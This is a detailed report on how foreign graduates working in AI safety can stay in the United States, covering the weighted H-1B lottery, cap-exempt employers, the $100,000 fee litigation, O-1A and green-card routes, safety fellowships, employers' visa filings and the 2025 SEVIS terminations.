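A safety researcher who wants to stay in the United States after OPT usually needs an H-1B or an O-1A, and then a green card. Companies can get a new H-1B only through a lottery, which now favours people with high salaries. Universities and research non-profits can sponsor an H-1B without the lottery. The O-1A has no lottery, but it requires a record of achievement that many people do not yet have when they finish a PhD.

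### The H-1B lottery

An H-1B job must require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. The visa lasts up to three years at first and normally six in total. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1Bs a year under the cap, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. Employers register candidates in March, and USCIS selects which ones they may file petitions for. Filing opens on 1 April for jobs that start on 1 October.

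Every candidate used to have the same chance in each H-1B draw. DHS's final rule, *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), gives better-paid candidates more entries. The Department of Labor publishes four wage levels for each occupation in each area, with Level III at about the local median. An offer that reaches Level IV gets four entries, and one at Level I gets a single entry. The rule took effect on 27 February 2026, and the first weighted registration ran from 4 to 19 March 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Finalizes Wage Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule, Effective Feb. 27, 2026*.

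| Wage level | Entries | DHS's estimate for one year | At least one selection in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 15.29% | 39% |
| II | 2 | 30.58% | 67% |
| III | 3 | 45.87% | 84% |
| IV | 4 | 61.16% | 94% |
| Old system, any level | 1 | 29.59% | 65% |

The last column is the chance of being selected at least once in three years, 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the chance in one year. At Level I, the chance of not being selected is 84.71% in one year and 0.8471³, or 61%, three years in a row, which leaves 39%. At Level II, the chance of not being selected three years in a row is 0.6942³, or 33%, which leaves 67%. The calculation assumes that an employer registers the candidate every year, that their wage level and the odds stay the same, and that the three draws are independent. A selected candidate still needs USCIS to approve the petition.

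DHS's estimates of the chance of selection are rough. They assume about 320,000 candidates a year, with 28% at Level I, 55% at Level II, 12% at Level III and 5% at Level IV. DHS calculated the chances for the higher levels by multiplying the Level I chance by the number of entries, but a person's other entries stop counting once USCIS has drawn one of them. Correcting for this with the same inputs gives a chance of about 17% at Level I and 52% at Level IV, and hardly changes the Level II estimate. Over three years, the chance of being selected at least once is about 43% at Level I and 89% at Level IV.

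The estimates are also based on a single draw for everyone. In practice, USCIS first draws from all the candidates and then holds a second draw among those with advanced American degrees, so someone with an American PhD should have a somewhat better chance of selection than the table shows.

The pool of candidates has probably changed too. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) mentions a reported 92% fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, which would improve everyone else's odds. Employers that raise their offers to get more entries would lower the odds for other candidates.

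Large AI companies probably pay most of their researchers enough to reach the upper wage levels. A small for-profit safety group in San Francisco may not, because the thresholds are based on local salaries. If two employers register the same person, USCIS uses the lower wage level, so a second registration from a lower-paying start-up can reduce a candidate's chances.

A computer scientist who graduates in May 2027 and works on OPT until June 2030 can enter the lottery in March 2028, 2029 and 2030. An employer that makes an early offer could also register them in March 2027, before they graduate. A policy graduate with only 12 months of OPT gets one attempt after graduation, or two with an early offer. At Level II, a single attempt fails about 69% of the time.

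### The cap-gap rule

OPT often runs out in early summer, months before a new H-1B can start. Under the cap-gap rule, in paragraph (f)(5)(vi) of the student regulation, a graduate's status and work permission continue automatically if the employer files a cap-subject petition and asks for a change of status before OPT expires. The extension lasts until the H-1B starts or until 1 April of the following year, whichever comes first. Before January 2025, it ended on 1 October, and people whose petitions were still pending had to stop work.

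If the computer scientist whose OPT ends on 30 June 2030 is selected in March, the employer must still file the petition by 30 June for the scientist to keep working. If the employer files during the 60-day grace period afterwards, the scientist may stay in the country but not work. If USCIS denies the petition, the extension ends, and the scientist normally has 60 days to leave or find another status.

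A researcher who leaves the country while the change of status is pending generally abandons that request. USCIS can still approve the H-1B petition, but the researcher has to get a visa from a consulate before coming back to work.

### Employers outside the cap

Universities, non-profit and government research organisations, and non-profits affiliated with universities are exempt from the H-1B cap. These employers can file H-1B petitions at any time of year, and the job can start as soon as USCIS approves the petition. The cap-gap rule does not cover their petitions, so they need to file well before the researcher's OPT runs out.

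A non-profit research organisation qualifies only if the Internal Revenue Service has recognised it as tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3), (c)(4) or (c)(6) of the tax code and research is "a fundamental activity" of the organisation. Until January 2025, research had to be its main activity. The current wording suits groups that combine research with policy work or teaching. Eligible research can be basic or applied, and can be in the social sciences and humanities as well as the natural sciences, so an AI governance institute can qualify.

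USCIS keeps no list of cap-exempt organisations. The employer claims the exemption in each petition and has to prove it, usually with its tax letter, founding documents and evidence of research such as publications, budgets and staff. Some safety groups tell applicants that they are cap-exempt, but an applicant should ask whether USCIS has already approved a petition on that basis. An organisation that mainly lobbies, makes grants or runs courses would find the research test harder to pass. If a fiscal sponsor is the legal employer, the sponsor has to qualify, however much research the project does.

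Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is a type of for-profit company, so it does not qualify as a non-profit. But a company can get an H-1B cap exemption for an employee who spends at least half their working time at a qualifying institution, on work that directly furthers that institution's mission. A safety start-up might use this rule for a researcher based mostly in a Berkeley lab.

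A non-profit can also qualify through affiliation with a university. One way is to sign a formal written agreement with the university that sets up an active working relationship for research or education. Contributing directly to the university's research or teaching must also be one of the non-profit's fundamental activities, so an occasional joint paper would not be enough.

The exemption belongs to the job, so a researcher who moves from an exempt employer to a company generally has to go through the lottery. The company registers them in March, and if USCIS selects them, they can move in October. If they aren't selected, they can keep their exempt job and try again the next year. At Level II odds, a researcher who tried five times would have about an 84% chance of being selected at least once. But the years at the exempt employer count towards the six-year limit, so a researcher who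 is selected late may have little time left to work at the company.

A researcher can also keep the cap-exempt job and work part-time for a company, if the company files its own petition. USCIS does not require a cap number for the second job while the exempt job continues, but the researcher needs one to stay at the company after the exempt job ends. People whom USCIS has already counted under the cap do not need a new number, and they can usually move from a company to a non-profit and back without another lottery.

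### The $100,000 fee

President Trump's proclamation of 19 September 2025, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, imposed a $100,000 payment on H-1B petitions for workers "currently outside the United States", with exceptions in the national interest. USCIS guidance that October confirmed that students who change status inside the country do not owe it. A student who leaves the country while the change is pending could still owe the payment, because the case would then go through a consulate.

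The US Chamber of Commerce sued to block the $100,000 H-1B payment, but in December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld it under the president's broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners. The appeals court there agreed to expedite the Chamber's appeal, according to National Law Review's *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court* (2026).

Twenty states then won in Massachusetts, where Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the fee on 8 June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He held that the administration had exceeded its authority and intruded on Congress's power over immigration policy and taxes. On 12 June the court paused part of the decision so that the government could seek a longer stay, according to the law firm Fredrikson (2026). USCIS could therefore demand the payment again until 24 July, when the appeals court in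 Boston refused to suspend Sorokin's ruling any longer (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

The proclamation was due to expire in September, but Trump extended it for another year (Reuters, *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026). On 30 September a second judge, Haywood Gilliam in Oakland, blocked the fee because USCIS and the State Department had not followed the required rule-making procedures. The next day, Ramesh reported that the government was not collecting it (*$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, 2026). The proclamation now runs until 21 September 2027, so the fee could still return if the government wins on appeal.

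Even then, most students would not owe the fee, as long as they stayed in the US until USCIS approved their change of status. The fee matters more to researchers a company wants to hire from abroad, including graduates who have already gone home.

The $103,265 replacement fee, which DHS (2026) proposed on 25 August, would affect students directly because it would apply to every cap-subject petition, including those for people with American master's degrees and doctorates. According to *DHS Proposes New $100K H-1B Fee Through Formal Rulemaking*, a guide for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips, this includes petitions for people already in the country on another status. Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins (2026), writes that employers will have to pay the fee for petitions filed in 2027 if DHS finalises the rule in time, but it expects significant legal challenges.

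Cap-exempt employers would not pay the fee, nor would employers extending the H-1B of someone already counted under the cap. But a researcher who had only worked for exempt employers would need a cap-subject petition to join a company, so the company would apparently owe the full fee. The fee would not depend on the employer's size. A frontier AI company might accept paying $103,265 on top of a researcher's salary, but a small for-profit safety group might have to give up on the hire.

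The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that the fee could reduce demand below the 85,000 available places, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Issues Proposed Rule Imposing $103K Fee on Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026). USCIS would then not need a lottery, and a researcher whose employer could pay the fee would no longer risk losing it.

### The O-1A for researchers with a strong record

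The O-1A has no minimum salary. An applicant needs either a major international prize, such as a Nobel, or evidence for at least three of eight criteria. A new PhD in AI safety will nearly always have to use the criteria.

| O-1A criterion | What a new safety PhD could show |
|---|---|
| Nationally or internationally recognised awards for excellence | A best-paper prize at a leading conference, or a major dissertation award |
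| Membership of associations that require outstanding achievement | Usually nothing, since ordinary professional societies admit anyone who pays |
| Published material about the person and their work | A substantial article about their research in a major publication |
| Judging the work of others | Completed peer reviews for NeurIPS, ICML or a journal |
| Original contributions of major significance | A method or test that other groups use, with citations and expert letters |
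| Authorship of scholarly articles | Papers in journals or the proceedings of leading conferences |
| A critical or essential role at a distinguished organisation | Possibly a lead role on an important project, but rarely an internship |
| High salary compared with others in the field | A contract with an AI company that pays well above the norm |

Papers and reviewing are the easiest to document. A PhD student who has published several papers at leading machine-learning conferences will often have reviewed for them too. The student needs proof of having completed the reviews, because an invitation to review isn't enough.

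An award could meet the third criterion. Best-paper prizes are stronger evidence than travel grants or prizes open only to students at one university. Someone without a suitable award would have to rely on the importance of their research or, if they have a company offer, on salary. To show importance, they need evidence that their research has affected the field. A safety test they designed that several AI developers now use would be good evidence, but a supervisor's letter praising their thesis would be weak evidence.

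Much AI safety research appears first on blogs and forums. In these applications, a widely read post may help show influence, but it is weaker evidence of scholarly authorship than a conference paper. A researcher who expects to need an O-1A therefore has a reason to turn some of that work into formal publications.

Meeting three criteria does not guarantee approval, because USCIS then considers all the evidence to decide whether the person has sustained national or international acclaim and is among the small percentage at the very top of the field. A new PhD with three papers, a few peer reviews and a minor prize could meet the criteria and still fall short of this standard.

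An American employer or agent must file the O-1A petition, since researchers cannot file their own. The petition normally includes a written opinion from a peer group or expert in the field. Approval lasts up to three years, and the employer can apply for extensions, with no fixed limit on the total stay. For an extra fee, USCIS acts on the petition within 15 working days, though that may mean requesting more evidence. The cap-gap rule does not apply, so a researcher on OPT who wants to keep working without a break needs approval before their work permit expires.

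### Green cards without an employer

A green card lets a researcher change jobs, work alone or start an organisation without another visa petition. Employers can sponsor one, but this often requires them to advertise the job and show that no suitable American is available. Researchers can also petition for themselves through two routes.

The EB-1A is for people with extraordinary ability. Its criteria are nearly the same as the O-1A's, with two more for the arts, and the applicant again needs to meet three. USCIS also judges whether the person is, overall, at the top of the field. It tends to be stricter about this than for the O-1A, so an approved O-1A does not guarantee an EB-1A.

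The other route is the national interest waiver, in the EB-2 category. The applicant needs an advanced degree or exceptional ability, and must then satisfy a test from a 2016 decision, *Matter of Dhanasar*:

- the proposed work has substantial merit and national importance
- the applicant is well placed to carry it out
- on balance, the country would benefit from waiving the usual job offer and labour-market test

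The EB-2 national interest waiver can suit safety researchers whose record is too thin for an EB-1A. A PhD who plans to develop tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models could explain why the work matters to national security. They could show that they can do it with their own papers and with letters from people who use their research. USCIS assesses the applicant's own plan, so general claims about the importance of AI safety will not be enough.

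University researchers and some company researchers may also qualify for the EB-1B, a green card category for outstanding professors and researchers. It requires an employer's petition and at least three years of research experience, but no labour-market test. Research done during a PhD counts only in limited circumstances, so a new graduate may have to wait.

An approved petition gives the researcher a place in a queue. Congress allows roughly 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and people born in any one country can generally receive no more than 7% of the total. Researchers are placed in a queue by country of birth, so an Indian-born researcher with Canadian citizenship still waits with other people born in India.

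The State Department publishes the date each queue has reached. In January 2026 the EB-2 queue had reached mid-2013 for people born in India and 2021 for people born in China. The EB-1 queue had reached early 2023 for both groups. People born in most other countries had no wait in EB-1 and a roughly two-year wait in EB-2. These dates change every month and sometimes move backwards.

The EB-1A queue is shorter for Indian applicants than the national interest waiver queue, so the EB-1A is valuable even to someone who can already get a waiver. Researchers can file for the waiver first and for the EB-1A when their record improves, and they generally keep their earlier place in the queue. An H-1B worker who has an approved petition but no green card available can extend beyond six years in steps of up to three years. An O-1A worker can also keep extending while they wait. A researcher on OPT has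 no similar extension, and an immigrant petition may make it harder to renew a student visa, because the applicant must show that they intend to leave the US.

### The May 2026 memo on applying from abroad

When a researcher reaches the front of the queue, they can normally apply for the green card without leaving the United States, through a process called adjustment of status. While USCIS considers the application, it can give them a work permit that does not depend on a particular employer.

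In May 2026 USCIS appeared to end this arrangement for most people. Its spokesman, Zach Kahler, said that anyone in the country temporarily who wanted a green card would have to return home to apply, except in "extraordinary circumstances". The policy memorandum behind the announcement, PM-602-0199 of 21 May, is narrower than the announcement itself, according to JURIST's *US immigration memo directs most green card applicants to apply from abroad* (2026).

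The memo reminds officers that adjustment is discretionary, so they can refuse it even to someone who meets the legal requirements. Morgan Lewis' *USCIS Issues New Policy Memorandum on Adjustment of Status* (2026) says the memo describes this as USCIS's "consistent and longstanding approach". Columbia University's *USCIS Issues Policy Memo and Press Announcement on Adjustment of Status* (2026) explains that officers must weigh all the relevant factors, and that adverse ones may lead them to refuse the application, leaving the person to apply through a consulate. One adverse factor is an attempt to avoid the ordinary consular process. Since adjustment is an alternative to that process, an officer could count this factor against almost any applicant.

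By 29 May, DHS had softened its account of the policy, describing the memo as a reminder to officers and not a major change, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS Directs Green Card Applicants to Undergo Adjustment of Status* (2026). Individual officers would decide who had to apply abroad. The memo appears to remain in force on those terms, so researchers can still apply from inside the country, but the result is less certain than before.

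A refusal could force a researcher to leave their job for months while a consulate handles the case. H-1B holders have some protection because the law expressly allows them to seek permanent residence while on a temporary visa. Someone who applies for it while still on OPT is at greater risk, since an officer may ask why they want to stay permanently after getting a student visa on the basis that they would leave.

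## How safety employers and PhD programmes take in foreign students

Foreign graduates on OPT can take many AI safety fellowships and jobs without an employer's visa petition. Their options after OPT runs out depend on the employer. Anthropic and several research non-profits sponsor work visas for permanent staff by filing the petition, but Anthropic does not sponsor its research fellows. A PhD takes much longer, but it lets a student do safety research at a university for years before using any OPT.

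### Fellowships

Safety fellowships pay people, often newcomers, to work on a research project for a few months with an experienced mentor. When Anthropic started its programme in early 2025, it told applicants that fellows would not officially be its employees. In its August 2025 notice, it offered $2,100 a week for two months, with a possible four-month extension, and a partner company was to employ the fellows. Anthropic would not sponsor visas, but it could "support Fellows on F-1 visas who are eligible for full-time OPT/CPT".

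Anthropic had dropped that sentence by January 2026 and instead required fellows to "have or independently obtain full-time work authorization" in the United States, Britain or Canada. The wording was the same in March 2026, when the fellowship lasted four months and paid $3,850 a week. OPT appears to meet the condition. CPT is less clear because the university grants it only for a particular placement, so the student needs the programme's cooperation. Students who plan to use CPT should ask Constellation, the Berkeley organisation that handles the applications, before they apply.

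Anthropic reported in January and March 2026 that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. By the autumn, it reported that more than 200 people had taken part and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company full-time. The second percentage could be lower because some people turn down offers, not because the programme became less successful. If the 35% applied to all 200, about 70 fellows would have joined Anthropic. The company does not report how many of them were on OPT.

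Graduates need to apply for OPT before they know whether they have a fellowship place. In September 2026 the University of Southern California's engineering careers office recommended the Anthropic Fellows Program's January 2027 cohort to students graduating in December (USC Viterbi, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, 2026). Applications were due by 18 October. UC Santa Cruz's *Understanding F-1 and J-1 Visas* puts OPT processing at three to four months. A student whose degree ends in mid-December could apply to USCIS from mid-September and might have a work permit by January. A student who waited to apply until a fellowship offer came in November might not have one until February or March.

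A January start also gives the graduate one fewer attempt at the H-1B lottery. Suppose their OPT starts on 15 January 2027 and Anthropic hires them permanently after the fellowship ends in May. The company can first register them in March 2028, two months after their initial OPT ends. With the STEM extension, they can enter the lottery in 2028 and 2029 before their work permission ends in January 2030. Someone who starts OPT in July gets three attempts. A policy graduate without the extension gets none, because even the 60-day grace period ends before USCIS accepts petitions in April. That graduate would need an O-1A or a cap-exempt employer by January 2028, or an employer willing to enter them in the March 2027 lottery while they were still a fellow.

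Constellation runs its own fellowship, Astra. The *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* offers $8,400 a month for six months from September 2026 and accepts students on OPT or full-time CPT, with DSO approval. Unlike Anthropic, Constellation also supports J-1 exchange visitor visas, so people without an American degree can come from abroad. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety.

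MATS, a 12-week research programme in Berkeley and London, also provides J-1 visas for non-American participants, who must then attend full-time, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Anyone who cannot get a visa can probably join from London, but MATS does not offer visa support there. The programme pays $1,600 a week and provides housing.

It is less clear whether MATS suits someone on OPT. MATS describes its stipends as private grants for independent research and an educational seminar, and grant-funded independent research fits the OPT rules least well. Fellows have mentors and a 40-hour week, which should help. A graduate who wants to use OPT should ask their DSO about this before accepting. Switching to a J-1 would avoid the problem, but the graduate would give up F-1 status and any remaining OPT.

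The J-1 can also make it harder to get a later job. Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country after their visit. According to *Career Hires*, Berkeley Lab's guide for managers, they can't get H-1B status until they have met this requirement or obtained a waiver. Whether the rule applies depends mainly on who funded the visit and the visitor's home country, so a fellow should check before accepting the visa.

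MATS (2026) reported in January that roughly half its fellows were international and that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. The first figure includes people who came directly from other countries, so it does not show how many were foreign students at American universities. The success rates are also hard to interpret because MATS and Constellation choose people who already want to work in safety, some of whom would have found jobs without a fellowship.

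### Permanent jobs

Anthropic treats permanent staff very differently from fellows. Its general policy, printed below the fellowship terms in both the August 2025 and March 2026 notices, is "We do sponsor visas!" The company says it can't do this for every role or candidate, but it promises to make every reasonable effort once it has made an offer, and it retains an immigration lawyer to help. Anthropic will therefore try to get a visa for a fellow who receives a permanent offer, though it has to use the H-1B lottery like any other company.

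METR, as a research non-profit, can avoid the H-1B lottery. In a March 2026 advertisement for an infrastructure engineer, METR (2026) told applicants that it "can likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa for this role", but the job required at least eight years' experience, which ruled out new graduates. In an older notice covering its jobs generally, METR said that it expects to be able to sponsor technical staff but would consider sponsoring non-technical staff only in exceptional cases.

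Junior staff may have less chance of sponsorship even in research. In an earlier hiring announcement, METR offered sponsorship for every listed job except research assistant, the one a new graduate would be most likely to get. Someone on OPT could have taken that job but would have needed a promotion or another employer before their OPT ran out.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley with more than 30 staff, sponsors visas for employees who work there in person. It can also hire people remotely in most countries, so a researcher who loses permission to stay in the US might be able to keep the job. In its job listing *Research Scientist*, FAR.AI asks for a PhD or several years of research experience and offers $120,000 to $190,000 a year.

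FAR.AI's hiring process includes a paid trial of one or two weeks. METR typically holds a two-day trial, which its *Careers* page says is paid "subject to visa and other restrictions". These trials can pose a problem for foreign students who have not graduated, because they generally cannot do paid work off campus without CPT or OPT. FAR.AI is willing to look for another way to test people who cannot do a trial. Students should raise this with the employer before the trial, since they can lose their immigration status by doing unauthorised work.

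The evidence on Redwood Research is weaker. Its careers page does not mention visas and refers people who want a fellowship to MATS and Astra. The careers charity 80,000 Hours labels its job-board entry, *Redwood Research*, with "visa sponsorship", but that is the charity's description and not a promise from Redwood. Around 2022 Andy Jones, then an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on a forum that he believed Redwood was using cap-exempt H-1Bs, and that several people had joined OpenAI the same way while it was still a charity. OpenAI is now a company and would have to use the lottery for a new hire.

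### What employers have filed

Before petitioning for an H-1B, an employer files a labor condition application with the Department of Labor, committing to a minimum wage and certain working conditions. The department publishes these applications, and several websites republish them. They are the best public check on whether an employer that offers sponsorship has ever tried to provide it. The table also includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

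| Employer | Type | Labor condition applications |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | 10 in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 156 in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Company | 20 certified in January to March 2025, 63 in the same months of 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Non-profit | 18 from November 2022 to January 2026 |
| MIRI | Non-profit | 10 from 2021 to 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Non-profit | 7 from 2022 to 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | 3 in 2023 and 2 in 2025 |
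| Redwood Research | Non-profit | 10 positions, all in 2022 |

The OpenAI figures come from a Business Insider analysis, reported in Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026). Anthropic's certified applications rose from 10 to 59 over the same period, while Google's fell. These totals cover whole companies, so some of Anthropic's extra applications were presumably for engineers and other staff outside safety. Google's decline likewise does not show whether Google DeepMind's safety teams sponsored fewer people.

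Most of the other figures come from Ellis, an immigration-services company that republishes the government's data. Ellis counts applications for the E-3, a separate work visa for Australians, together with those for the H-1B, but the two can be told apart by case number. H1B Salary Data's *Research Engineer at Anthropic, PBC $215,000* identifies a case whose number begins with "I-203" as an E-3, and three of the 18 case numbers in Ellis' *FAR AI, Inc* (2026) begin that way. FAR.AI has therefore filed 15 H-1B applications, nine for research or programming jobs and six for managers, including one for its chief executive in 2023.

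The 15 applications may cover fewer than 15 people. FAR.AI filed three for project managers in August and September 2023, all at $95,000, and withdrew one. It also filed E-3 applications for a chief operating officer in November 2022 and November 2024, at the same salary. An E-3 lasts two years, so the second was probably a renewal for the same person. Salaries USA's *Redwood Research Group, Inc* lists nine identical rows for machine-learning researchers on $96,970, all dated 15 February 2022. These could be nine jobs or repeated copies of one record. Redwood now advertises research posts at $350,000 to $850,000, so the old filings are a poor guide to how it hires today.

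Filing dates suggest which employers use the H-1B lottery. An employer that wins a place in March usually files the labor application between March and June, for a job that starts in October. FAR.AI filed 13 of its 15 H-1B applications at other times of year, as one would expect from a cap-exempt employer, although extensions and transfers from other employers can also happen at any time. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and field-building, filed two H-1B applications on 29 March 2023, which could have been lottery cases. It filed two more in November 2025, for a research engineer and a programme director, according to Ellis' *Center for AI Safety, Inc* (2026). Anyone with an offer from the Center may want to ask whether it is cap-exempt.

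The answer matters more now that the lottery favours higher salaries. In the Anthropic E-3 record, the Level III wage for a computer research scientist in San Francisco is $171,621. The Center for AI Safety's research engineer was to earn $120,000, which is below that level, so the job would get at most two entries if it were in the same occupation and had to go through the lottery. Anthropic's median salary for sponsored jobs is $280,000, according to Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC*, so many of its candidates should get three or four entries.

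The records also include policy staff. Ellis' *Future of Life Institute* lists seven applications, including ones for a policy researcher, a US policy specialist, an AI safety investigator and three AI engineers. Because the institute campaigns and makes grants, it may find it harder than FAR.AI to qualify as a research organisation exempt from the H-1B cap. Ellis' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2026) reports that MIRI has 15 staff and filed three applications in 2025 alone. The job site Jobright reports that METR has a record of H-1B sponsorship in the government data but does not give a number.

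Ellis also labels Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute as employers that do not sponsor green cards, because neither has filed an application for the labour-market test. The label is misleading because several green-card routes do not require that test. The records therefore cannot show whether either employer helps its staff to stay permanently.

A certified application is only weak evidence of a hire, because the Department of Labor approves nearly all of them. It certified 409,668 and denied 2,557 in the nine months to June 2026, according to its *LCA Selected Statistics FY2026 Q3* (2026). That is a denial rate of 0.6%, excluding withdrawn applications. The employer must still file a petition with USCIS, and a company usually has to win the lottery before it can file. A single application can also cover several jobs. Employers requested about 844,000 positions in those nine months,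 roughly two per application.

Graduates on OPT do not appear in these records because their employers do not file labor condition applications for them. The public file also omits information that identifies individuals, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *LCA Record Layout FY2023 Q2* explains, so a reader cannot follow a particular graduate from OPT to an H-1B. Job notices describe only what an employer is willing to do, and an employer that advertises sponsorship may still prefer a candidate who doesn't need it. None of the employers here publishes the number of foreign graduates it has hired or turned away.

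### The PhD route

Students who want to join a university safety group normally apply to a department, usually computer science, rather than to the group itself, and find a supervisor who works on safety, such as one at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Once admitted, foreign students can work on campus as research assistants for up to 20 hours a week in term without using OPT or CPT. A PhD student may therefore do five years of paid safety research and still have all 36 months of OPT available to STEM graduates.

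American doctoral programmes in computer science generally cover tuition and pay a stipend, whatever the student's nationality. Outside fellowships can be more restrictive. The National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, one of the best known, is only for US citizens, nationals and permanent residents, but the Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships, for PhD students who work on existential risks from AI, have been open to all nationalities. A student with outside money costs a supervisor less, so citizenship rules can put foreign applicants at a disadvantage even in departments that fund everyone they admit.

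Internships, which usually require CPT, let PhD students try out an employer before they graduate. The 12-week summer MATS programme fits into a vacation, but Anthropic's fellowship is too long because it takes four months of full-time work. A PhD student would probably need to take time out of term for the fellowship and persuade the DSO that it is part of the curriculum. Students who do 12 months of full-time CPT become ineligible for OPT, and the fellowship would use up four of those months.

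After the PhD, a postdoctoral post at a cap-exempt university can keep someone in the country without the H-1B lottery, but some posts don't come with visa sponsorship. MIT's *Visa Questions* (2025) describes a postdoctoral fellowship for which neither MIT nor its departments will sponsor a visa. Foreigners without a green card or similar status can apply only if they earned their PhD at an American university and have OPT, which may be extended by 24 months. A Nigerian with a doctorate from Oxford, for example, could not take the post on OPT.

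Managers at Berkeley Lab can hire foreign graduates of American universities on OPT, or bring in researchers on a J-1 for up to five years or an H-1B for up to six. The lab pays $2,185 for an H-1B, while J-1 scholars pay their own visa fees. If the J-1 would come with the two-year home requirement, the H-1B is the better choice for a postdoc who hopes to move to a safety company later.

### A master's degree or a PhD

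| | Master's | PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | One to two years | Five to six years |
| Cost | Students usually pay tuition | The university usually pays tuition and a stipend |
| OPT with a STEM degree | 36 months | 36 months, even after using OPT for a master's |
| H-1B lottery | Eligible for the extra draw for advanced degrees | The same |
| O-1A or EB-1A | Difficult without a separate research record | More realistic, with papers and peer reviews |
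| National interest waiver | Meets the degree requirement | The same, usually with stronger evidence |
| University postdocs | Not eligible | Eligible |

A master's leads to a job much sooner than a PhD. Someone who starts a two-year master's in September 2027 could begin OPT in July 2029 and enter the H-1B lottery in 2030, 2031 and 2032. Someone who starts a six-year PhD at the same time would graduate in May 2033, almost a year after the master's graduate's OPT ended. By then, the master's graduate would have three years of pay and experience, but at the odds for a Level II wage, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the three lotteries would have selected them.

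A PhD can cost more overall than a master's because of lost earnings, even though tuition for a master's is often tens of thousands of dollars a year. A PhD student with a stipend of $45,000 earns $75,000 a year less than FAR.AI's lowest research scientist salary, or $300,000 less over four extra years of study. This comparison overstates the master's financial advantage, because few people get such a job straight after a master's. FAR.AI would expect several years of research experience from an applicant without a PhD.

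Other safety employers care less about doctorates. Anthropic does not require one for its fellowship, and it asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience for permanent staff. In an early survey of its technical staff, Jones found that 12 of 24 had PhDs, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning. The company was tiny then, and the survey is weak evidence of how it hires now, but it shows that people could get technical jobs there without a doctorate in machine learning.

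A PhD helps more with immigration because the research record a student builds up along the way can support an O-1A, an EB-1A or an EB-1B. But a private employer needs at least three full-time researchers to sponsor an EB-1B, so the smallest safety groups cannot use it. The degree itself makes little difference to the lottery or to the national interest waiver, which requires at least a master's, according to slides by the law firm Goss Associates (2026).

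A student who already has good papers is probably better off doing a master's and then a fellowship, since they can start work sooner and may qualify for an O-1A anyway. A funded PhD is safer for someone without a research record, especially if they want to work for a company and cannot count on the H-1B lottery. Many American PhD programmes also let students leave with a master's after about two years, having paid little or no tuition, and apply for OPT at that level.

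## The interview pause, revocations and social-media checks since 2025

Since early 2025 the US government has revoked thousands of student visas, paused visa interviews, started checking applicants' social media and, for about six months, stopped deciding applications from people of certain nationalities. Graduates on OPT who remain in the US avoid most of this, because they don't need a visa to stay. But in spring 2025 ICE terminated the SEVIS records of thousands of students and graduates inside the country, including some on OPT. Lawsuits later led it to restore the records.

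News reports often treat four different actions as one:

| Action | Who takes it | Effect on someone already working on OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a visa | State Department | They need a new visa to return from abroad, and ICE may terminate their SEVIS record or try to deport them |
| Terminating a SEVIS record | ICE, through SEVP | Their university will probably tell them to stop work |
| Refusing a new visa | Consular officer | None while they stay in the US, but after a trip abroad they may be unable to return to their job |
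| Holding an application | USCIS | They get no decision on a work permit, a STEM extension or a green card |

### The SEVIS terminations of spring 2025

In mid-March 2025 DHS began checking foreign students against the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a national police database, in what staff called the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. Universities saw student records change to "terminated" but did not know how DHS had chosen those records until 29 April, when Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, a senior DHS official, at a hearing. The best account of the method is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025).

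Watson testified that 10 to 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran just under 1.3 million names through the database in two to three weeks. They found more than 16,000 matches. After checking whether each match was the right person, they were left with just over 6,400 names, about 0.5% of the students. DHS sent these to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 visas that were still valid. The other students' visas had expired, which is lawful for someone already in the country. SEVP then terminated records in both groups.

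A match in the NCIC database does not mean that someone has committed a crime, because the database includes people who were arrested but never charged, as well as missing persons and crime victims, according to *Details on the "Student Criminal Alien Initiative"*, part of a guide by the American Institute of Physics. Watson said his staff had reviewed the matches case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. But emails about the plaintiff, Akshar Patel, suggest that officials then made the final decisions quickly. DHS sent the State Department a list of 735 students, including Patel, late on 1 April. The State Department replied the next afternoon, and 15 minutes later a DHS official wrote "Please terminate everyone in SEVIS".

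Patel's match was a reckless-driving citation for speeding in Texas, and the case was dismissed. He had already told the government about it at least twice. One of his lawyers represented about 125 students in similar cases and said none had received any notice. In another case, listed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the student's match was an expunged arrest for disorderly conduct and public drunkenness. The district attorney had dropped the charges.

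The government later rechecked the matches and found that it had confused 23 people, about 0.4% of the 6,400, with someone else. That figure counts only mistaken identity, so it excludes Patel, whom DHS had correctly matched to a trivial record. AIP could not establish whether the review at either department had spared anyone.

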